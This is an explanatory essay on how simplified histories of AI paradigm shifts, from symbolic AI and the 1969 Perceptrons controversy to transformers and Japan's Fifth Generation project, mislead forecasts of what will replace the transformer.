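# How simplified histories of AI paradigm shifts distort forecasts of the next one

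## The standard history of AI and the forecasts drawn from it

The standard history of artificial intelligence (AI), as textbooks, talks and news articles usually tell it, has three steps. From the 1950s, researchers wrote rules for machines to reason with, an approach known as symbolic AI. In the early 2010s, neural networks, which learn from examples, took over. In 2017, a new kind of neural network called the transformer appeared, and it has dominated work on language ever since.

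Many people use the standard history of AI to forecast what comes after the transformer, and their forecasts conflict. Some think a successor is overdue. Others expect one to arrive suddenly, from researchers the field now ignores. A third group thinks the transformer will last.

### The history as people tell it

Geoffrey Hinton opened *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* by claiming that AI has had two paradigms since the 1950s. One, inspired by logic, treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by rules, while the other, inspired by biology, treated it as learning the strengths of connections in a network. Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that almost everybody chose logic, which did not work very well, and that neural networks suddenly began to work much better around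 the start of this century.

A symbolic program stores knowledge in a form people can read. Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, contained several hundred if-then rules about bacterial infections, which its programmers wrote with doctors. To reach a diagnosis, it searched for a chain of rules that led from the symptoms to a conclusion.

A neural network contains no such rules. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Hinton's example for Mounk is a network that recognises birds. A unit in the lowest layer might have positive weights from three pixels on the left and negative weights from three on the right, so it switches on only where the left side is brighter, which marks an edge. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges that could be a beak or an eye, and units above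 those to a beak and an eye in the right positions. The weights start as random numbers and are then adjusted automatically. The simplest method would be to change one weight slightly, check the answers on a few hundred pictures, keep the change if they improved, and move to the next. With a billion weights, that would take far too long. Back-propagation, which Hinton helped popularise in 1986, works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how every weight should change at once.

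A network's architecture is the layout of its computation, as distinct from its training method, data and size. The leading architecture for language before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, updating a fixed-size memory after each one. Information needed later has to remain in that memory through all the updates in between. Training is also slow, because each step depends on the one before. *A Transformer Alternative Emerges* explains that transformers avoid this limit by processing all the positions of a training text in parallel.

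"Attention Is All You Need", a paper by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer. Its central operation, attention, lets each token in a text draw directly on other tokens. The model represents tokens as lists of numbers and scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then mixes in information from the other tokens in proportion to these scores. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about two million for 2,000. Linear attention and its relatives, such as the Mamba architecture, return to a running memory of fixed size, so their computation only doubles when the text doubles in length. Even so, nine years after the Google paper, MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* reported that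 every major large language model (LLM) on the market used transformers.

### Kuhn on paradigms and textbooks

This history takes its vocabulary from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm is at its core a model solution, so convincing that a scientific community bases further work on it. With it comes a shared view of which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles inside the paradigm. When an important puzzle goes unsolved for long enough, a crisis may follow, and the community may move to a rival paradigm if one is available. Kuhn calls that move a scientific revolution. People in AI use "paradigm" more loosely, for almost any dominant technique.

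Kuhn also had a theory of why scientists misremember their own past. After a revolution, authors rewrite textbooks to teach the field's current problems. They mention earlier scientists only where the earlier work fits those problems, so students come to believe that past generations were working on today's questions. Scientists distort the history of their own research in the same way. John Dalton, the founder of chemical atomic theory, left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at it. All three describe an early interest in the proportions in which elements combine, the subject that made him famous. Kuhn thought that the problem of proportions occurred to Dalton only along with its solution, when his creative work was nearly complete, and that his real innovation was to bring questions from physics and meteorology into chemistry.

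The historian Thomas Haigh, in *The History of AI*, counted seven early AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from Stanford or MIT, two centres of symbolic AI. The first really successful textbook, by Patrick Winston, left out neural networks altogether, although Winston worked on computer vision and machine learning. Elaine Rich, in her 1983 book, gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, writing that "none of them have met with any degree of success". A student in 1983 would have taken symbolic AI to be the whole field, while a student today is more likely to learn about it as the approach that failed before neural networks succeeded.

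Kuhn's complaint applies only partly to the standard history of AI, though. He thought that textbooks hide revolutions and make science look like steady accumulation, whereas the standard history of AI highlights its revolutions. But like those textbooks, it selects whatever led to the present. It usually leaves out, for example, the statistical methods that flourished in the 1990s without neural networks.

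Many historians of science have stopped using Kuhn's scheme. Haigh writes that the idea of a paradigm shift has been unfashionable among them since the 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) calls it controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever taken place. AI may still have changed abruptly, but anyone who expects another revolution because sciences develop through revolutions is relying on a pattern that specialists doubt.

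### Two changes of different kinds

Neural networks and symbolic AI both go back to the 1950s, by Hinton's own account, but which of them people called AI has changed. Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the field's name as a brand. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the brand narrowed to symbolic work, while research on neural networks continued under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. Why neural networks ended up outside the brand is disputed, and much of the dispute is about the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the past decade or so, "AI" has come to usually mean neural networks.

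Much else changed along with the name. Haigh contrasts a field in which people formulated the rules, programs searched using rules of thumb, and governments funded academics with one in which systems train themselves on large amounts of data and make statistical predictions, and investors provide the money. The questions also changed, from how people reason to how they perceive. Together, these changes could fairly be called a paradigm shift in something like Kuhn's sense.

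The move from LSTMs to transformers was much narrower. Both are neural networks that engineers train by back-propagation on the same kinds of text and can score on the same tests. Researchers could switch without adopting a new view of intelligence. However much better the transformer performed, it was a new architecture within an approach the field already accepted.

The standard history offers a forecaster one example of a change in what counts as AI, from symbolic AI to neural networks, and one example of a change of architecture, to the transformer. These are different kinds of change. If symbolic AI led from the founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 until a neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, it led for 56 years. The transformer followed five years later. Averaging those two intervals does not indicate how long the transformer will last.

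### "A replacement is due"

Some people forecast the next paradigm shift by averaging the intervals between past ones. *What Comes After LLMs?* (2026), a post on a personal technology blog, claims that roughly every three years something newer replaces the architecture everyone is betting on. Its timeline lists transformers in about 2017, diffusion models for images in 2020 to 2022, and language models reaching the general public in 2022. From this pattern, the post predicts the first production systems with non-transformer architectures by 2027 or 2028.

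The entries on this timeline did not each replace the one before. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it bit by bit, became the leading method for generating images, while the transformer remained the leading architecture for language. ChatGPT, the main event of 2022, was a transformer. The timeline shows no change in the leading architecture for language after 2017, so it does not show a three-year cycle there.

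The post predicts that the successors will be hybrid models, which mix full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. But it also reports that such hybrids were already in use, including China's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. If hybrids count as successors, the forecast had already come true when it was made. Otherwise, most of the post's evidence doesn't show that a shift is under way.

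The two readings differ in the same way that replacement differs from absorption. In replacement, a new approach displaces the old one at the frontier, as transformers displaced LSTMs. In absorption, the leading approach incorporates a rival's ideas but keeps its own name and most of its parts. A transformer with some attention layers swapped for Mamba layers looks more like absorption, and a forecaster who counts it as replacement will overestimate how often replacement happens.

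The same few dates can also support the opposite expectation. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's expected remaining life is about equal to its current age. The transformer is nine years old, so the essay's middle estimate for an equally revolutionary successor is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. These figures fit a simple formula in which something of age *a* survives at least *t* more years with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). For *a* = 9, the probability of survival is one half at nine years and three quarters at three. The essay uses these estimates to warn that needing a new paradigm would not push human-level AI into the distant future.

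The longer the transformer goes without being replaced, the more overdue a replacement looks to a forecaster who assumes a three-year cycle, and the more durable the transformer looks to one who applies Lindy's law. The history contains too few cases to show whether architectures become more likely to be replaced as they age, so it can't be used to choose between the two forecasts.

### "It will come suddenly, from a rejected minority"

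The neural network part of the standard history is about a few stubborn researchers who turn out to be right. Kuhn's book encourages readers to expect this pattern. He wrote that a new paradigm begins with one or a few people, who are usually young or new to the field and so less committed to its rules.

Hinton applied the lesson to his own work in September 2017. In an interview that Steve LeVine published on the news site Axios, quoted in Briggs's *What Neural Nets Really Are*, Hinton said he had become "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation and wanted to throw it all away and start again. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) also quotes him as saying that the future depends on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I ...".

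Hinton was talking about a training method, not an architecture, and he did not say that the break would be sudden. People tend to add the suddenness when they retell the rise of neural networks, as Hinton himself did to Mounk. But he clearly expected the next advance to come from a dissenter, even though mainstream researchers had published the transformer paper that summer. They worked at Google, as Hinton then did, and trained their model by back-propagation. Other scientists at the conference where he spoke told Axios that back-propagation still had a core role, and so far they have been right.

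Every field rejects many minority approaches, and most of them stay obscure because they do not work. The standard history of AI includes only the one that succeeded, which makes the expectation that the next breakthrough will come from a rejected approach look better founded than it is.

### "The transformer is the end point"

In June 2024 the chip start-up Etched (2024) staked its business on the transformer by announcing Sohu, a chip that could run nothing else. It conceded that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the transformer. It argued mainly that model designs had converged. AI models used to change a lot, but GPT-2 and Llama 3, leading models released five years apart, had nearly identical designs and differed mainly in scale.

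Etched also gave a reason for the convergence to last. It calculated that only 3.3 percent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a general-purpose AI chip, do the matrix multiplication these models depend on, because most of the rest are used to make the chip flexible. A chip built for a single architecture could be far faster, and a rival architecture would then have to run better on general-purpose chips than transformers ran on specialized ones. This argument is stronger than the observation that the standard history currently ends with the transformer, because it explains how investment in the leading architecture makes it harder to displace.

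Etched has since reduced its dependence on transformers remaining dominant. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that the company later switched to chips that support a variety of architectures. *Partnering with Etched*, by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, lists Mamba among the designs that Etched's system runs well. The change is only weak evidence about the transformer's future, because a chip maker may want a wider market whatever it believes about transformers. Transformers also kept their lead in the two years after the announcement.

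### What a testable forecast has to state

In early 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain" as transformers were over LSTMs, as quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He was speaking to a room of students, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Altman may well be right, but no event could show him wrong, because he named no date, task or measure of the gain.

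A forecast of replacement has to include what will be replaced, for which tasks, and by when. Hinton's target was back-propagation, Etched worried about the transformer as a whole, and much current research aims to replace only full attention. Any of these could be replaced while the others remain in use. The forecast has to name the tasks because a method can take over in one area and not another, as diffusion models did in image generation but not in language.

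The hardest thing to specify is how different the successor must be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a useful family tree of methods, in which the difference depends on how far back the new system and today's language models share an ancestor. A hybrid with some Mamba layers branches off after the transformer. The systems that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, hopes for would branch off before the transformer but still within deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else, which would branch off earlier still.

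Small changes in a forecast's wording can decide whether it comes true. Suppose someone predicts that on 31 December 2028 the language model with the top score on a named test will contain no full-attention layers. That would be a real break with the transformer, and the prediction could easily fail. If the prediction requires only that some layers lack full attention, a hybrid of the kind already in use in 2026 would satisfy it. In either case, the forecaster also has to specify what evidence will settle the prediction, because companies often keep the designs of their best models secret.

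## Perceptrons, 1969: the book said to have ended neural network research

In the standard history, a book made neural networks disappear from AI for more than a decade. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who both worked on symbolic AI at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the best-known neural network of the time, in 1969. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a chapter of an online university course, says that the theorems were correct but that the AI community's interpretation of them led to a near-complete abandonment of neural networks. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a stronger version of this belief, in which the book led to an "AI winter" with no AI research at all for a decade and a half. That episode is disputed, and symbolic AI was growing for much of that time.

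In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) checked the story against documents from the period and interviews with participants, including Minsky. He found that two of the three main American neural network groups had already moved to other work by about 1966.

### The perceptron and its learning rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron in 1958. His Mark I machine had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Each of the machine's 512 association units received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. The association units fed eight response units through connections with adjustable weights. Training changed only these weights, which is why people now call the perceptron a single-layer network.

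A response unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only after a mistake. Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "and", which means outputting 1 only when both inputs are on. It starts with weights of 1 and 0.2 and a threshold of 1.5. With both inputs on, the total is 1.2, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The rule then raises the weight of each active input by 0.5 and lowers the threshold by the same amount, giving weights of 1.5 and 0.7 and a threshold of 1. Now the unit wrongly outputs 1 when only the first input is on. The rule makes the opposite correction, lowering the first weight to 1 and raising the threshold to 1.5. After that, the unit gets all four combinations of inputs right and the weights stop changing.

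Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights can perform a task, his learning rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe this at first. The claim turned out to be mathematically correct, and he began to worry instead about tasks that no setting can perform.

Press coverage of the perceptron went far beyond what the theorem proved. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the project, announced it to the press in July 1958, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The demonstration was a computer simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field. It could not have told squares from triangles placed at random, because a perceptron treated two images as similar if they covered much the same part of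 the retina. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in print. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, of which he thought the most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations.

### A task that one layer of weights cannot do

The simplest task that a single-layer network cannot do is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The third column of the table shows the condition that a single-layer network's weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and threshold, *t*, must meet in each case. The last two columns show how a network with one extra unit handles the same cases.

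| Inputs | Correct output | Single layer needs | Extra unit's output | Total at the output unit (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* | 0 | 0, so it outputs 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* | 0 | 1, so it outputs 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* | 0 | 1, so it outputs 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it outputs 0 |

The two middle rows together require *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is at least zero, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must also be greater than *t*. But the last row requires that *w*₁ + *w*₂ not exceed *t*. No weights meet all four conditions, so no learning rule can find them. The result can also be shown geometrically. If the four input pairs are the corners of a square, a single unit can only separate them with a straight line, with outputs of 1 on one side. The two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, so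 no straight line separates them from the other two.

One "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes "and". The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, plus the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the hidden unit's signal cancels them.

Researchers knew all this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, published in the same journal volume as a major paper by Minsky. Hawkins added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate layers. In the example above, a person chose the weights. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output of the unit it is adjusting, and the task specifies that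 only for the last unit, not for the hidden one.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with a large retina and limited each association unit to input from a small part of it. Without such a limit, a single unit could do the whole task, and combining many would add nothing. They defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit, and asked what order various tasks require.

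To compute parity, which is whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that takes input from every point. With two points, parity is XOR. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs units that take input from more and more points as the retina grows, without limit. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

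One of their proofs about connectedness repeats the XOR argument on a larger scale. It uses a disconnected figure so long that no association unit receives input from both ends. Changing either end alone connects the figure, but changing both leaves it disconnected. Let *s* be the response unit's total for the original figure, minus the threshold. The left-hand change adds *a* to *s*, and the right-hand change adds *b*. To classify the original figure and the two single-change figures correctly, the perceptron needs *s* to be zero or negative and both *s* + *a* and *s* + *b* to be positive, so *a* and *b* must be positive. With both changes, the result is *s* + *a* + *b*, which must also be positive, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

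Minsky and Papert pointed out that simple programs on ordinary computers could do these tasks with very little memory. They wrote only a few sentences about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had already published work on training multilayer networks in 1965, as had Shun'ichi Amari in 1967.

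In a 1970 review, David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, disputed the importance of even the proven results. He wrote that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and can hardly tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. He argued that a machine that models human perception need not do better. Rosenblatt had indeed aimed to model people. In a 1960 statement reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), he said he wanted to learn how far it was feasible to duplicate human learning. Block's reply works well for parity but is weaker for connectedness, because people see at a glance whether a simple figure is in one piece, and Rosenblatt himself had listed a closely related problem among his most baffling.

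Block had a better argument about the choice of machine. Rosenblatt's group regarded the single-layer perceptron as a "temporary handhold" on the way to more complex networks, but Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival project at Stanford, similarly told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics but defined the perceptron so narrowly that Minsky and Papert could prove it incapable of anything. By then, though, Widrow had stopped working on neural networks.

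### Why the three groups moved on

With his student Marcian Hoff, Widrow had invented a learning rule called least mean squares (LMS), which adjusts each weight in proportion to the error. LMS worked for one layer. They also had a procedure for two adjustable layers that succeeded in some small experiments, but they never found a general rule. Widrow recalled that they "tried to adapt multilayer networks" but that he could not imagine a way to do it. LMS was working very well in antennas that adapted to suppress a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar methods to correct distortion on telephone lines and to cancel echoes. By the mid-1960s Widrow had given up the frustrating work on multilayer networks for the more rewarding applications of LMS.

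At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a group led by Charles Rosen built a neural network machine called Minos, but they also failed to train more than one layer, and their funding ran out in 1966. Some of the group were impressed by an MIT program that turned photographs into line drawings and matched them with stored shapes. SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its researchers LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and the group went on to build Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements. Rosen remembered needing up to two years to persuade the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund the robot, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons.

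Rosenblatt kept at it, and in his last years was working on a perceptron that was to see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story. But he could not raise enough money for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who helped award ONR's grants, said they were about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, because Rosenblatt was not offering a large practical payoff. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at ONR earlier, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

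Other circumstances worked against Rosenblatt. He never received a security clearance, which Yovits attributed to Rosenblatt's involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and a rule attached to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted its support to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

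### The same methods under other names

Some of this work survived outside AI. Haigh, who surveyed early textbooks and found little in them about neural networks, cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Mendon-Plasek found that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s thought of their field as pattern recognition or machine learning. He argues that pattern recognition was never just a branch of AI. Its largely separate community did much of its work in engineering schools and could continue without a place in the AI textbooks.

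The two communities lost touch with each other. In 1986 Widrow went to a neural network conference in Snowbird, Utah, where a speaker mentioned his work from 1963. Nobody there knew him by sight, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. By then, even cheap modems contained a chip that ran LMS, which Widrow described as a neural network with one neuron. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, interviewed the head of the AI group at Manchester University, who called neural networks the most recent of AI's few successes. Rosenblatt had announced the perceptron 36 years earlier, but the university's computer science degree probably gave students the impression that neural networks were newer.

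Still, the engineers kept using and improving single-layer methods, and a filter with one neuron does not help anyone train a hidden layer. That problem, which Widrow and SRI had failed to solve, received much less attention. The people who worked on multilayer and other complex networks in the 1970s, such as Stephen Grossberg, were mostly isolated from one another.

### The revival of 1986

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that back-propagation could train hidden layers. According to Communications of the ACM, the revival that followed took place largely outside the leading AI centres, and Rumelhart was a psychologist.

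Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A slight change in a weight usually had no effect on such a unit's output, so there was no way to tell from the output which way to adjust the weight. The method Rumelhart and his colleagues used depended on replacing the abrupt switch with a smooth S-shaped curve. If *x* is the total input to a unit, its output is *o* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), and the slope of the curve is *o*(1 − *o*). Every small change in a weight then produces a small change in the output, which makes it possible to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

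For an output unit with output *o* and target *t*, the error signal is *o*(1 − *o*)(*t* − *o*). A hidden unit has no target, so its signal is its own slope, *o*(1 − *o*), multiplied by the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each times the connecting weight. Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and feeds one output unit, with a weight of −2, and the output unit's error signal is 0.1. The hidden unit's signal is then 0.25 × (−2) × 0.1 = −0.05. The minus sign means the hidden unit should have been less active. Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant, the receiving unit's signal and the sending unit's output.

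Parts of backpropagation were already old by the mid-1980s. Olazaran found the phrase "back-propagating error correction procedure" in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, which admitted that he had no quantitative theory of how such networks would perform. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent technique in the 1970s. Werbos said that he told Minsky he could train multilayer networks, and that Minsky was not interested. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently arrived at similar methods in the mid-1980s.

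This time people paid attention. A conference on neural networks in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in 1987 had 1,500.

### Two versions of the history, and Papert's reply

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how the book acquired its reputation. According to the "official" interpretation, the debate had shown that neural networks had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, which was establishing itself as an institution and needed legitimacy. Such a history could strengthen the case for symbolic AI. In 1976, for example, two of the field's founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their view that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols.

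After 1986, researchers retold the history in favour of neural networks, and the book became an injustice to a good idea. In a 1988 study of neural networks, DARPA (formerly ARPA) wrote that Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem, "whereupon" the agency largely abandoned the field for symbolic AI. Both versions of the history treat the book as the turning point, and both largely leave out the failed attempts to train a second layer and the groups that left the field before the book came out.

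Minsky's account also shifted. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He blamed the book's thoroughness, which had left no easy problems for students. He opened his talk at a 1988 neural network conference by saying that everybody seemed to think he was the devil.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told the new version as a fairy tale. Neural networks are Snow White, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsman, sent to kill her so that her sister, symbolic AI, can have all the military's money. They bring back a pig's heart as false proof that she is dead. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to believing that neural network research was wasting funds, but he denied that they had set out mainly to kill the approach. He wrote that they had wanted to know which tasks suited which machines,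 and that more than half the book was about things perceptrons can do. He blamed the outcome on AI's habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence. Because the field judged every mechanism as good or bad for everything, he argued, it was bound to treat a study of what one kind of network could not do as proof against all neural networks.

This explains how readers came to misuse the theorems, but it does less to excuse Minsky and Papert, who had themselves called the multilayer extension sterile. Papert's doubts about the revival were also too broad. He noted that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. He and Minsky warned that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because they rested on toy problems and networks would scale badly. It was fair to say in 1988 that nobody had shown the methods would work at a realistic size, but the warning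 was wrong as a forecast. Today's large language models are neural networks trained by back-propagation, at a scale far beyond anything in that debate.

### How much damage the book did

Several people who worked on neural networks in those years remember real harm. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote that everyone in the field felt the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition, and described their attitude to his own discoveries as politically hostile. Opposition from prominent researchers could do a lot of damage because funding came from so few sources. Olazaran cites an estimate that ARPA provided about 75 percent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974.

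Minsky and Papert's campaign against perceptrons began years before their book came out, so its publication date does not clear them of blame. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961. Papert joined him at MIT in 1963. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 people were seeking money for bigger machines that did not seem to be making progress, and that he and Papert tried to work out the theory at that time. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". SRI's funding ran out soon afterwards.

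The campaign may therefore have contributed to the decline of the 1960s, but the evidence for other causes is stronger. Widrow and the SRI researchers both said they could not train a second layer, and they had no reason to invent a failure of their own. The two ONR officials explained Rosenblatt's lack of money without mentioning Minsky's theorems. The book is more likely to have prolonged the decline than to have started it. It probably did more harm in the 1970s, when it had a reputation as the final word and someone like Werbos, who had a solution to the training problem, could not get others to consider it.

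### From one design to a whole approach

Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold. A single layer of weights cannot compute XOR, and anyone who predicted from the book that Rosenblatt's original design would never learn to see was right.

Predicting the end of neural networks also required assuming that nobody would find a good way to train hidden layers. The theorems did not address this. The evidence was that a few small groups had failed over less than a decade, almost all of them using units that switched abruptly between 0 and 1. Their failure justified expecting little progress in the next few years, but not ruling out every network that anyone might design later. Replacing the abrupt switch with a smooth curve was enough to overturn the assumption.

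Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher at SRI, remembered reaching a narrower conclusion when his group changed direction in the mid-1960s. He thought the group had gone about as far as it could with neural networks, but that the networks would still have some use in the future. He told Olazaran this after the revival, so hindsight may have improved his memory, but the forecast he described is the one the evidence of the 1960s supported.

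## The Fifth Generation project and the turn to statistics, 1973 to 2000

In the decade after *Perceptrons*, symbolic AI had most of the field's money and prestige, and many people expected it to produce the next era of computing. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) acted on that expectation by starting the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that reason by logic. The engineers roughly met their speed targets, but hardly anyone adopted the machines. Meanwhile, a group at IBM was getting computers to recognise speech by using statistics about which words follow which. By the early 1990s, statistical methods had taken over language processing, though the standard history usually skips them.

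### A forecast with a budget

By the usual count, the first generation of computers used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors, the third used integrated circuits and the fourth used denser chips. The Japanese planners wanted the fifth to differ in how it computed. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, said that a committee chose its goals over more than a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981, according to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). The committee wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second.

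MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* presented logical inference over stored knowledge as the core of future information processing. *Research and development*, a 1986 paper on the project, predicted that logic programming could become "a new, unifying principle in computer science".

In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Carol, and Carol is a parent of Dan. To find Ann's grandchild, a program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, might first try Bob as Y, find no children listed for him, then try Carol and reach Dan. A parallel machine could try Bob and Carol at the same time,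 so logic programming seemed well suited to parallel hardware.

MITI spent about ¥54 billion on the project over eleven years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million, while the yearly dollar figures in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) assume a weaker yen and add up to about $327 million. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, told *Creative Computing* (1984) that "the real impact" would be on personal computers, not on mainframes or supercomputers.

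### What the project delivered

ICOT's first machine, a workstation called PSI, made about 35,000 inferences per second, which beat its target. The second version was about ten times faster. ICOT later built parallel machines, including one with 512 processors. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report a measured speed of 150 million inferences per second, near the lower end of the planned range.

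The Fifth Generation project's machines could do useful work. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, describes a theorem-proving program that solved open problems in mathematics. One problem took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken about a month on a single processor.

But combining Prolog with parallel hardware was difficult. Going back from Bob to Carol is simple for one processor but complicated when many are working on the same question. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), ICOT's main language, KL1, therefore left out the ability to go back. Where several rules might apply, KL1 used the first one that passed an initial test and dropped the rest. If that rule led to Bob, the program could not return to Carol unless the programmer had written the search by hand. KL1 was based on a language that Furukawa considered the project's most important achievement.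 *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* argues that leaving Prolog behind reduced the project's impact.

In June 1992, foreign researchers came to Tokyo to evaluate the results. Shapiro (1992), whose own work had influenced KL1, joked that the workshop resembled "psychological warfare" by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present. Speaker after speaker praised the project and asked MITI to keep ICOT open. Because these speakers favored logic programming, their admissions of failure are stronger evidence than their praise. Shapiro wrote that supporters had hoped to show beyond doubt within ten years that logic programming was superior, and had not done so. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the science an outstanding success but put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*,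 concluded that special hardware gave knowledge-based systems no speed advantage over general-purpose hardware.

Bibel suggested as a reason that general-purpose machines may improve enough to catch up while engineers are still building a specialised one. Furukawa reported that the number of gates on a chip was quadrupling every three years. If the speed of ordinary computers grew at that rate, a specialised machine designed to be four times as fast as existing ones would lose its advantage over three years of development. Bibel still believed that logic programming would eventually need its own hardware.

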